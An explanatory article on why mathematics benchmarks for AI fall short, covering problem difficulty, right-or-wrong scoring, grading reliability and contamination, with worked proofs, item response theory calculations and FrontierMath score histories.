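# Why mathematics benchmarks for AI fall short: difficulty, right-or-wrong scoring, unreliable grading and contamination

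## How AI systems are tested on mathematics

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare what AI systems can do. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and write their answers piece by piece.

In December 2024, Frieder, Bayer and colleagues wrote in *Data for Mathematical Copilots* that most mathematics benchmarks for AI stopped at or below undergraduate level, marked answers only as right or wrong, lacked reliable automatic grading, and soon leaked into the training data of new models. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then, and some of these criticisms now apply less than others.

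### The parts of a benchmark

Most benchmarks consist of problems, an answer key, a grader and a score. The answer key lists the answers that count as correct, including any that are mistaken. The grader marks each answer and can be a person, a program that compares the answer with the key, or a second language model, known as a model judge. The score is usually the percentage of problems the system got right.

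That percentage normally comes from binary scoring, in which each answer earns full credit or none. The alternative is a rubric, which lists the points available for each part of a solution.

The grader often checks very little of what the model wrote. In MATH, a widely used set of contest problems, the model can reason at any length but must put its final answer in a marked box, and the grading program compares only the contents of the box with the answer key. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a solution to a school problem about two daughters who plant flowers. The working correctly reaches 5 flowers each, but the last line gives the answer as 6, so the solution would earn no credit under a rule that checks only the last line.

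### One problem in three formats

In a well-known pattern, the sums of consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 appear to be the square numbers. For example, 1 + 3 is 4, 1 + 3 + 5 is 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 16. A benchmark designer could turn this fact into a test item in three ways.

A final-answer test checks only the end result. A problem might be to find the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, for which the correct answer is 10,000. A program can mark thousands of such answers in seconds at almost no cost, which explains much of the format's popularity. But a model that guessed the rule from three small cases gets the same mark as one that can explain why the rule is true.

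A question on a proof-based test, in which the grader reads the whole argument, would instead be worded "Prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*²." A good answer could run as follows. The rule holds for *n* = 1, since 1 = 1². Suppose it holds for some number *k*. The next odd number is 2*k* + 1, and adding it to *k*² gives *k*² + 2*k* + 1 = (*k* + 1)², so the rule also holds for *k* + 1. It therefore holds for 1, then 2, then 3, and so on for every positive whole number.

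No program can mark this proof by matching it against a stored text. Another solver might draw a square of *n* by *n* dots and cut it into L-shaped layers of 1, 3, 5 and more dots. That proof is just as valid but shares hardly a word with the one above. The grader has to follow the argument, which takes an expert's time for harder problems.

The remaining format is the formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People generally leave that checking to a computer because of the number of steps. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. It is the most popular of its kind among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, and comes with a large library of already verified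 mathematics called Mathlib. In Lean the odd-number problem and its proof look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The statement comes before the word `by`. Its sum runs over *i* from 0 to *n* − 1, so the terms are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The proof comes after `by` and closely follows the written one. The `zero` line proves the starting case, here *n* = 0. The `succ` line assumes the rule for *k*, naming it `ih`, then adds the next odd number and uses the built-in command `ring` to do the algebra.

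In most formal benchmarks, the designer supplies a statement and the model must prove it. Lean then accepts the proof or reports an error at a particular line. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) includes a screenshot of an unfinished proof that no fraction squares to 2. Lean has underlined in red the line meant to show that the fraction's numerator and denominator share no factor. This claim is true of any fraction in lowest terms, but the code meant to justify it does not work, so Lean does not accept the proof.

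This check is reliable only for the statement as someone typed it into Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) stresses that a theorem's statement and its proof are separate, and that a reader still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the problem in ordinary language.

### The main families of problems

Mathematics benchmarks range from primary-school exercises to research problems. The easiest are school word problems. The standard example is GSM8K, which has 8,500 exercises in basic arithmetic that take two to eight steps. Contest problems come next. MATH has 12,500 of them from high-school competitions, and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) suits automatic marking because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Olympiad problems, especially those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, need little advanced knowledge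 but a lot of ingenuity, and contestants must write full proofs. FrontierMath contains research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check.

The newest type of benchmark uses unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Unsolved problems have no answer key, so Lean's proof checker verifies the proofs instead.

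### The complaints of December 2024

Simon Frieder of the University of Oxford led the critique, and his co-authors included the Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers and specialists in machine learning and formal proof. Writing mainly for machine learning researchers, they argued that existing collections of problems were inadequate both for training a "mathematical copilot", a general-purpose assistant to help mathematicians with their daily work, and for telling whether one had been built. They wanted data on how people find proofs as well as finished proofs. Among other things, they proposed collecting "motivated proofs", an idea from the mathematician George Pólya, in which the author explains where each step came from.

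Frieder and colleagues' first complaint about tests in ordinary language was that most were too easy or impossibly hard, with few in between that could reveal a model's strengths and weaknesses. They separated two kinds of difficulty. Abstraction is the number of layers of definition a reader must master before the question makes sense, and sophistication is how clever the solution must be. Olympiad problems are high in sophistication and low in abstraction, so a model could do well on them and still do badly in graduate-level algebraic geometry.

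The next criticism was that benchmarks score answers only as right or wrong. Developers can't learn from a mark of "incorrect" how the model failed, because a slip in the last line gets the same mark as an approach that could never have worked.

Frieder and colleagues also thought no automatic grading deserved trust except in formal benchmarks, where a proof assistant does the checking. Other benchmarks matched final answers against a key, relied on imperfect model judges, or left the marking to people. No large collection allowed a program to check an arbitrary written proof, and they thought the language models of the time were too weak at mathematics to do the job. They had other objections to formal benchmarks, such as near-duplicate material in the libraries.

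Nearly every test consisted of one textbook-like question and one answer, which left out other work that mathematicians do, such as proposing conjectures, looking for counterexamples, searching the literature and finding analogies between theorems.

The last complaint was contamination, which occurs when test problems, their solutions or close variants appear in a model's training data or in material it can look up during the test. Once a benchmark is public, its makers cannot control where the problems end up, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

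The authors said that their account described the field as of December 2024, and they hoped that others would soon fix the faults. They also judged that fully automatic systems, able to develop theorems on their own, were still out of reach and would have to wait for good copilots.

### Where AI mathematics stands in December 2026

AI systems now solve famous open problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's Claude models. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in a joint announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent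 programs had checked it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors, and a rewritten version of 25 November that needs only about 76,000 lines. Binder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the preceding six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. In mid-2025 the headline achievement had been a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

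Faults in a benchmark affect strong systems differently from weak ones. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and a weak model can solve 40 of them but saw the answers to another 20 during training. It scores 60 instead of 40. Inflated scores of this kind were the main worry in 2024. Now suppose that five entries in the answer key are wrong. A system that solves all 100 problems correctly scores only 95 and ranks below a system that has memorized the key, which scores 100.

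Easy problems have a similar effect, even when the answer key is correct. When the best systems all score close to full marks, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them or show further improvement. This is called saturation. According to a Chinese-language report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), Epoch AI itself judged that even the hardest tier of FrontierMath reached saturation in September 2026. Scoring only the final answer can also conceal ability, because a system that could write a hundred-page proof gets the same single mark for answering "10,000" as one that guesses correctly.

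### What a score is for

How much any of these faults matters depends on what someone wants to do with the score.

One use of mathematics benchmarks is to compare models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, a record at the time, but 164 on the software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Such a ranking can remain reliable despite a lot of error if the error affects all the models equally. Five wrong answers in an answer key, for example, lower the scores of mid-ranked models by similar amounts and leave their order mostly unchanged, but they can change the order of the leading models, which are only a point or two apart.

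Tracking progress over time requires that the problems and the marking stay the same from year to year, and that any rise in the score come from ability. Contamination is especially harmful here because it tends to build up as a benchmark ages. Two models of the same generation may have seen the same leaked problems, so comparing them is still roughly fair, but part of their apparent gain over earlier models would then come from the leak.

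Adamczewski and Bloom argue that such measurements are still needed even when AI systems solve open problems, drawing largely on a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but seldom failures, so outsiders don't know how many problems a system attempted for each one it solved. Companies also often don't disclose the cost or how much human experts helped. In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, every model attempts the same problems on the same budget, without human guidance and inside the same harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and calls it repeatedly. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that a fixed test does not eliminate contamination, since parts of a solution may already be in the literature.

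Usefulness to mathematicians is the hardest thing to infer from a score, because the inference depends on how closely the test resembles their work. Frieder and colleagues accepted that GSM8K and MATH gave some information about a model's reasoning, but called them largely irrelevant to mathematical practice. Correct proofs on research problems are much better evidence, but correctness is only part of what a working mathematician needs. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade solutions for exposition and citation as well as correctness. The best entrant, a harness called ProofCouncil, solved 9 of the 10 problems, but a third of its answers received negative average marks for writing quality, which matters to anyone who has to read a proof and build on it.

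## Problems that are too easy or too hard

In December 2024 Frieder and colleagues listed 31 collections of problems and classed only three as graduate or research level. Two of these lacked automatic marking, and the third, FrontierMath, was a month old and closed to the public. Most of the other collections consisted of school exercises or contest problems. Frieder and colleagues recommended a graded series of tests to fill the gap between such problems and advanced mathematics. Building that series requires some idea of what makes a problem difficult and for whom.

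### Abstraction and sophistication

Frieder and colleagues separated two kinds of difficulty, abstraction (how many layers of definition a problem involves) and sophistication (how ingenious its solution is). A problem can have a lot of one and almost none of the other.

Problem 6 of the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad is sophisticated but not abstract. The task is to prove that if *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers and *ab* + 1 divides *a*² + *b*², then the quotient is a square number. For example, *a* = 2 and *b* = 8 give 68/17, which is 4.

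Anyone who knows school algebra can follow the proof, but few people would find it. Suppose some quotient *k* is not a square. Among all pairs with that quotient, take the one with the smallest sum, and call its larger number *a* and its smaller number *b*. Then *a* is a root of the quadratic equation *x*² − *kbx* + *b*² − *k* = 0. The trick is to look at the other root, which equals *kb* − *a* and is therefore a whole number. It also equals (*b*² − *k*)/*a*, so it is smaller than *a*, and it is not zero because *k* is not a square. It cannot be negative either, because a negative *x* would make *xb* + 1 zero or less while *x*² + *b*² stayed positive. Replacing *a* with this root gives a pair with the same quotient and a smaller sum, which contradicts the choice of the smallest pair.

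A routine graduate exercise is to prove that every non-empty open subset of an integral scheme is dense, meaning that it overlaps every other non-empty open subset. Schemes are the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry. To understand their definition, a student must know about commutative rings, their prime ideals, a topology on the set of those ideals, and sheaves, which attach a ring of "functions" to each open set. "Integral" means that in the ring of any non-empty open set, the product of two non-zero functions is never zero.

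The proof itself takes three lines. If two non-empty open sets did not overlap, a function on their union would be any function on the first set paired with any function on the second. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both non-zero, but their product is zero, which contradicts the definition of "integral".

Benchmark makers often describe difficulty by how long a person needs, which is yet another quantity. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The time also depends on the solver's background, since the exercise on schemes takes an algebraic geometer a few minutes and a newcomer months of study. Olympiad contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, and may spend most of that time looking for a trick that fits in ten lines. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers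 by hand is also slow, but it requires no abstraction or sophistication, and a computer does it instantly.

### Research and graduate material is not always hard

A language model is trained on many of the definitions that take a student years to learn, so abstraction may be less of an obstacle for it than for a person. Two benchmarks built from advanced material give some evidence on this.

To build *RealMath*, Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search research papers for theorems with a single exact answer and rewrite each as a question. In one batch, nearly 4,000 papers yielded 14,747 theorems. Only 407 had a suitable answer, and 280 questions remained after they removed trivial ones. A typical question is how many triangles a certain kind of graph contains, with the answer given as a formula in the size of the graph. The model under test also receives the text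 of the paper up to the theorem.

The best model that Zhang and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, correctly answered 49.1% of the questions from mathematics papers. The researchers then sorted the questions by how well older, weaker models had done on them. The o3 model scored 97.5% on the easy group, 81.4% on the medium group, and 27.9% on the hard group. All three groups came from research papers, so the source of a question is a poor guide to its difficulty.

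RealMath also tested models without the text of the paper. On questions from computer science papers, the score of a smaller model, o4-mini, fell from 42.3% to 21.6% without the definitions in the text, although it could often guess what the notation meant. RealMath is a weaker test of sophistication, because it requires exact answers and so excludes theorems that are interesting only for their proofs.

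*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 new multiple-choice questions on the content of master's courses in computational mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.9% and GPT-5 scored 90.6%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 70.4%. Each question has three options, so guessing earns about 33%. Corrected for guessing, the scores range from about 56% to 86%. Most models did worst on vector calculus, where none scored above 83.5% and many of the errors were wrong signs or misuses of the chain rule.

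Scores above 90% hardly support Raimondi and colleagues' conclusion that advanced computational mathematics remains a significant challenge for language models. Their sample questions are also fairly easy. One is to pick out the definition of the singular values of a matrix, and another is to compute the gradient of a function of three variables, which many students learn in their first or second year. Plenty of the material in graduate courses is easy for anyone who has learned the terms.

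### Why difficulty has to match ability

A test on which two models both score zero fails to separate them, just as a saturated test does. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, describes this mathematically. In its common two-parameter form, the probability *P* that a model solves a problem is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the problem's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope *a* sets how sharply *P*, the chance of success, rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, *P* is 0.5. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model 3.5 units above it succeeds 97%.

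How much a tester learns about θ from one answer depends on how fast *P* changes with ability, which is *aP*(1 − *P*), and on how much the result varies by chance, which is *P*(1 − *P*). Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives the item information, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). With *a* = 1, this is 0.25 at *P* = 0.5 but only 0.029 at *P* = 0.97. A tester would therefore need almost nine problems that the model solves 97% of the time to learn as much as from one that it solves half the time. The formula is symmetrical around *P* = 0.5, so problems that the model solves 3% of the time are just as uninformative.

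The number of problems matters too, because a different selection of problems of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score. For a model with a true success rate of *p*, the standard error of a score on *n* problems is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table gives the results of both formulas for a test of 41 problems, the number that Epoch AI keeps private in the current top tier of FrontierMath, and for a test of 10, the number in First Proof.

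| | Success rate 50% | Success rate 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the score, 41 problems | 7.8 percentage points | 2.7 percentage points |
| Error of the score, 10 problems | 15.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Error in estimated ability (θ), 41 problems | 0.31 units | 0.92 units |
| Error in estimated ability (θ), 10 problems | 0.63 units | 1.85 units |

When a model scores near full marks, the estimate of its ability becomes about three times worse, because a large difference in ability changes the score by only a point or two. The score itself looks more precise in this range.

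AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Frieder and colleagues judged the set too small to compare the system accurately with others. The standard error of that score is almost 7 percentage points.

### From school problems to FrontierMath

Mathematics benchmarks have tended to become too easy. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* gives a sample question from GSM8K. One school has a single class of 120 students, another has two classes each an eighth of that size, and the model must find the total number of students, which is 150. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, less than two years after the benchmark's 2021 release.

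MATH, also from 2021, stayed difficult for longer. One of its problems is to find all *p* such that 3(*pq*² + *p*²*q* + 3*q*² + 3*pq*)/(*p* + *q*) is greater than 2*p*²*q* for every positive *q*. The left side simplifies to 3*q*(*p* + 3), which leaves a quadratic inequality that holds for *p* between −1.5 and 3. But a negative *p* makes the denominator zero when *q* = −*p*, so the answer is 0 ≤ *p* < 3. When MATH was released, the best models scored about 5% and computer science PhD students about 40%. OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% in 2024.

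Scores near the top of MATH hid large differences in ability. Its creators associated a score of about 90% with an olympiad gold medallist, and Frieder and colleagues noted that a specialized version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already reached 91%. Yet Skuse reports that Google's dedicated olympiad systems solved only four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and three of the solutions took three days in total.

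The AIME and similar contests were the next to become too easy. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* combined results from three such tests, which it rated from 2 to 6 on a ten-point difficulty scale. The previous best models averaged 85% and Grok 4 88%, whereas a year earlier models could solve only the easiest of these problems.

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to last longer. As 量子位 relates, it recruited more than 60 mathematicians to write new, unpublished problems and released the first results in November 2024, when leading models solved fewer than 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao called some of the research-level problems extremely difficult and thought the hardest might hold out for several years. The benchmark now has four tiers:

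- Tier 1 is roughly at the level of hard undergraduate or olympiad problems, though solutions may use more advanced tools.
- Tier 2 problems suit an advanced graduate student.
- Tier 3 resembles the exploratory research problems of an early PhD.
- Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025, consists of research-level problems. Professors and postdocs wrote most of them by doing a research project of several weeks and condensing the result into a question with a checkable answer.

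FrontierMath grades only the final answer, as right or wrong. The model can reason at length and run Python programs, and it submits its answer as a short piece of code. Epoch AI's current rules allow up to a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

At first, AI models solved almost none of the Tier 4 problems. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported that the best model, o4-mini, solved 3 of the 48 private problems (6.3%). Most other leading models solved none, so the test could not show which of those was better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports 2% for Grok 4 and 19% for the later Gemini 3 Pro, with standard errors of 2 and 6 points. GPT-5 Pro first scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on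 FrontierMath*.

These scores are from the original version. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June 2026, after an audit found many faulty problems. It repaired 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, two of which are public. OpenAI's launch announcement for its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares scores on the corrected version. The highest score so far is from a run by Epoch AI, listed in *FrontierMath Tier 4* on the tracking site LLM Reference.

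| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Original | 6.3% | Wolf |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Corrected | 73.2% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Corrected | 87.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | OpenAI |
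| GPT-6.1 Sol | Corrected | 100% | LLM Reference |

Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. If a perfect solver had lost a point on each of the 19 faulty problems, it would have scored only 62% on the original version, so part of the jump from 38% to 83% probably comes from the repairs. Scores on the original version are not fully comparable with one another either, because Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025.

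GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, four more than Claude Fable 5.1 solved. That difference is too small to rank them reliably. Suppose Astra solved every problem that Fable 5.1 solved, plus four others. If the two models were equally good, each of those four results would be a coin toss, and four tosses all come out the same one time in eight. GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score is also an imprecise measure of ability, since a model with a true success rate of 93% would get all 41 right about one time in twenty.

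Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September 2026, when Astra solved the one problem that no model had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own, 量子位 reports. Epoch AI had once written that AI might not solve some of the tier's problems for decades, but solving them all took 14 months.

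Forecasts of difficulty can also fail when a problem's author doesn't know about relevant earlier work. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about and that let the model skip much of the intended work.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Each benchmark covers only a limited range of ability, so tracking progress over several years means combining many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks in mathematics and other fields. Its method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), uses the same curve as item response theory, but *P* is now the expected score on a whole benchmark. A computer program looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together.

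Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to link the benchmarks. In data from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini has an index score of about 142 and scores 78% on a mock AIME and 19% on the original Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath. If both tests had a slope of 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the formula would place the mock AIME about 13 points below the model and FrontierMath about 14 points above it, or about 27 points apart. An old model tested only on the mock AIME could then be placed on the same scale as a new model tested only on FrontierMath.

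The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures everything else against them. It illustrates the effect of slope with two equally difficult benchmarks. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, but about 35 more on WeirdML, a machine learning test with a slope of 0.08. The steeper test measures small differences well, but only over a narrow range.

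On this scale, a benchmark measures a model's ability much less precisely when it is nearly saturated. A LessWrong post, *A benchmark is a sensor*, estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 would place a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. These figures assume that scores are equally noisy everywhere, though the post acknowledges that noise tends to be lower near the extremes. With the sampling error of a simple right-or-wrong test, the uncertainty would grow a little over twofold between those two scores, instead of about fivefold.

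Ho and colleagues admit that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on software engineering and worse than predicted on a test with images. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index but 170 on the mathematics version. Performance also varies between areas of mathematics. In RealMath, o3 had its lowest score on questions from machine learning and one of its lowest on optimization, the two areas where Gemini 2.5 Pro did best.

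Still, the index agrees fairly well with an independent measure, the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long a person would need. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that time.

A more serious limit is that the index needs a supply of tests at the right level of difficulty. Ho and colleagues warned that their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all models still scored near zero on them. In late 2025 they estimated that the hardest tests were well beyond the best models, but Tier 4, one of the tests they analyzed, was saturated within a year. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores, adjusted to a common scale, lie between 10% and 90%. If the best models scored above 90% on nearly everything, the index could not rate them.

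### Would a graded ladder of problems work?

Frieder and colleagues wanted a series of tests that differ in the skills they measure as well as in difficulty. For instance, functional analysis would test how a model handles abstraction, and partial differential equations would test long, intricate calculations. The results would then show where a model starts to fail, which a single hard test cannot do.

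Easy tests are still useful for comparing weaker models, so the complaint about them is somewhat overstated. On CompMath-MCQ, the small models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B are 11 points apart, with a standard error of about 1 point on each score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are only 0.3 points apart on the same questions, which is too small a gap to tell them apart. People who build or choose small, cheap models can therefore learn a lot from a test that is useless for comparing frontier models. That is a reason to keep easy tests while adding harder ones.

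Spreading a test over several levels of difficulty makes the score at each level less precise. Forty problems spread over four levels leave ten at each, and a score of 50% on ten problems has a standard error of almost 16 percentage points. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the same trade-off for a test of 1,000 questions, which can measure a narrow range of ability precisely or a wide range roughly. Testers can reduce the imprecision by starting with a few problems from every level and then concentrating on the level where the model gets about half of them right, but they still need a large stock of problems at each level.

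The other objection is that models soon saturate any fixed benchmark, and the record since 2021 supports it. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. Generating problems automatically is a partial answer. RealMath's method can produce more than 70 new questions a month, but it does not make them harder as models improve.

Epoch AI's next level of difficulty is a set of unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and the four other models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested solved none. For Astra, Tier 4 was almost too easy and the Erdős problems were almost too hard, so by the item information formula, a problem from either set is about equally uninformative. In 2024, Frieder and colleagues saw a shortage of problems of intermediate difficulty around the undergraduate level. That shortage has since moved to the edge of what mathematicians themselves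 can solve. Filling it would take problems harder than those in Tier 4, each of which already took its author weeks of work.

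## What a correct final answer shows

Most mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, give credit for a correct final answer, however the model reached it. Anyone who concludes from such an answer that the model can do the mathematics assumes that the model could not have reached it by guessing, or by calculation or a pattern alone, and that its reasoning is sound.

### Guesses and patterns

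Guessing adds more to a score when fewer answers are plausible. If a model can solve a share *p* of the problems and guesses the rest correctly at a rate *g*, its expected score is *p* + (1 − *p*)*g*. On the AIME, where each problem has 1,000 possible answers, blind guessing adds almost nothing. It adds more on IneqMath, a benchmark of 200 inequality problems from *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). About half of its problems ask how two expressions compare and offer six options, such as "always greater". Always choosing the option that is most often correct gets 26% of these right, so a model that could solve half of them and guessed this way on the rest would score about 63%.

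A model can also guess the answer by working out small cases and looking for a pattern. This can work on Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used in a test of AI-written proofs.

The problem is about Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it. Take row *n*, raise every entry to the power *k* and add up the results. For which *k* is the total divisible by *n* + 1 in every row?

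Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so its total is 2 + 2ᵏ, which is divisible by 3 only if *k* is even. That rules out every odd *k*. For *k* = 2, the totals of rows 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 20 and 70, which are divisible by 3, 4 and 5 as required. For *k* = 4, the totals are 18, 164 and 1,810, which are also divisible by the same numbers. The natural guess that every even *k* works is correct.

These calculations cover only six of infinitely many cases, and the idea needed for the proof can't be seen from them. Suppose a prime power *p*ᵉ divides *n* + 1. Apart from its sign, each entry of row *n* leaves the same remainder on division by *p*ᵉ as an entry of a shorter row, row (*n* + 1)/*p* − 1. Each entry of the shorter row matches *p* entries of row *n*. Raising the entries to an even power removes the signs, so the total for row *n* leaves the same remainder as *p* times the total for the shorter row. Repeating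 this step *e* times gives the factor *p*ᵉ, and doing the same for every prime that divides *n* + 1 completes the proof.

A final-answer test would give full credit for "all even *k*", an answer that takes a few minutes of arithmetic to find. Petrov and colleagues required a proof, and none of the eleven models they tested averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

The model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame a common training method that rewards models for a final answer a program can extract. They think it teaches models to treat every problem as if it had such an answer.

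### Studies that graded the reasoning

Petrov and colleagues gave the models all six problems of the 2025 USAMO, with four attempts at each. Four judges with olympiad experience marked the solutions out of a total of 42 points, with two judges per problem. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the contest, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0, and the other seven models averaged 2.0 or less. Most of the points came from the two easiest problems.

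The most common fault was flawed logic, including unjustified steps that the models called trivial. The models also often generalized from patterns in small cases without proof. They almost always presented their solutions as complete.

Leading models had by then matched top human contestants on the AIME. Their low scores on the USAMO seemed to show that they could reach correct answers with weak reasoning, since the USAMO demands proofs, but the scores could also reflect the difficulty of the problems. The USAMO is a harder contest, for which students qualify through the AIME.

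Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *The Open Proof Corpus* by grading proofs on problems from an existing final-answer test. For the full collection, 13 judges spent four weeks marking 5,062 AI-written proofs of 1,010 problems as correct or incorrect. For 112 of the problems, the researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer and checked whether the proof was valid.

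Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores when only their final answers were graded. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by only 8% but o3's by almost 30%. Just 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

Judging errors may account for some of Gemini's small loss. Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the whole collection and agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs at a rate *q*, independently of the other, they agree with probability (1 − *q*)² + *q*², which puts *q* at about 5%. Judges with that error rate would reject about one in twenty proofs even if every proof were sound.

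The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning was far larger on IneqMath. Olympiad medallists wrote its 200 test problems, and Sheng and colleagues ran 29 models on them. One model judge checked the final answer, and four others checked the reasoning for generalizing from examples, logical gaps, reliance on rounded numbers and miscalculation. On average, the models answered 43% of the problems correctly, but only 5% of their solutions passed all five checks. Grok 3 mini had the most correct answers, 71.5%, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed them all. The o3 model had the highest share of solutions that passed them all, 21.0%, although it answered only 37.0% of the problems correctly.

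The format probably explains part of this gap. An IneqMath problem might ask for the largest *C* such that *a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*) for all positive *a* and *b*, rather than for a proof that *a* + *b* ≥ 2√(*ab*). Setting *a* = *b* = 1 shows that *C* cannot exceed 2, and a model that stops there has the right answer. The proof that 2 works is short, since *a* + *b* − 2√(*ab*) equals (√*a* − √*b*)², which is never negative, but the final answer doesn't show whether the model found it. Of all the solutions, 59.7% failed the check for generalizing from examples and 85.0% failed the check for logical gaps.

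The IneqMath figures also understate what some models could do. A solution fails if it has even one gap that an olympiad marker might penalize by a single point, and the model judges make mistakes. The main test also limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 7.0% of the answers right under that limit, but in a later experiment on 40 of the problems, 43% of its solutions passed every check.

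### Olympiad results since 2025

These failures mostly no longer apply to the strongest systems. In July 2025, four months after the USAMO, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that their systems had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions under the same criteria as the students' (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI did not enter and ran its own evaluation, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

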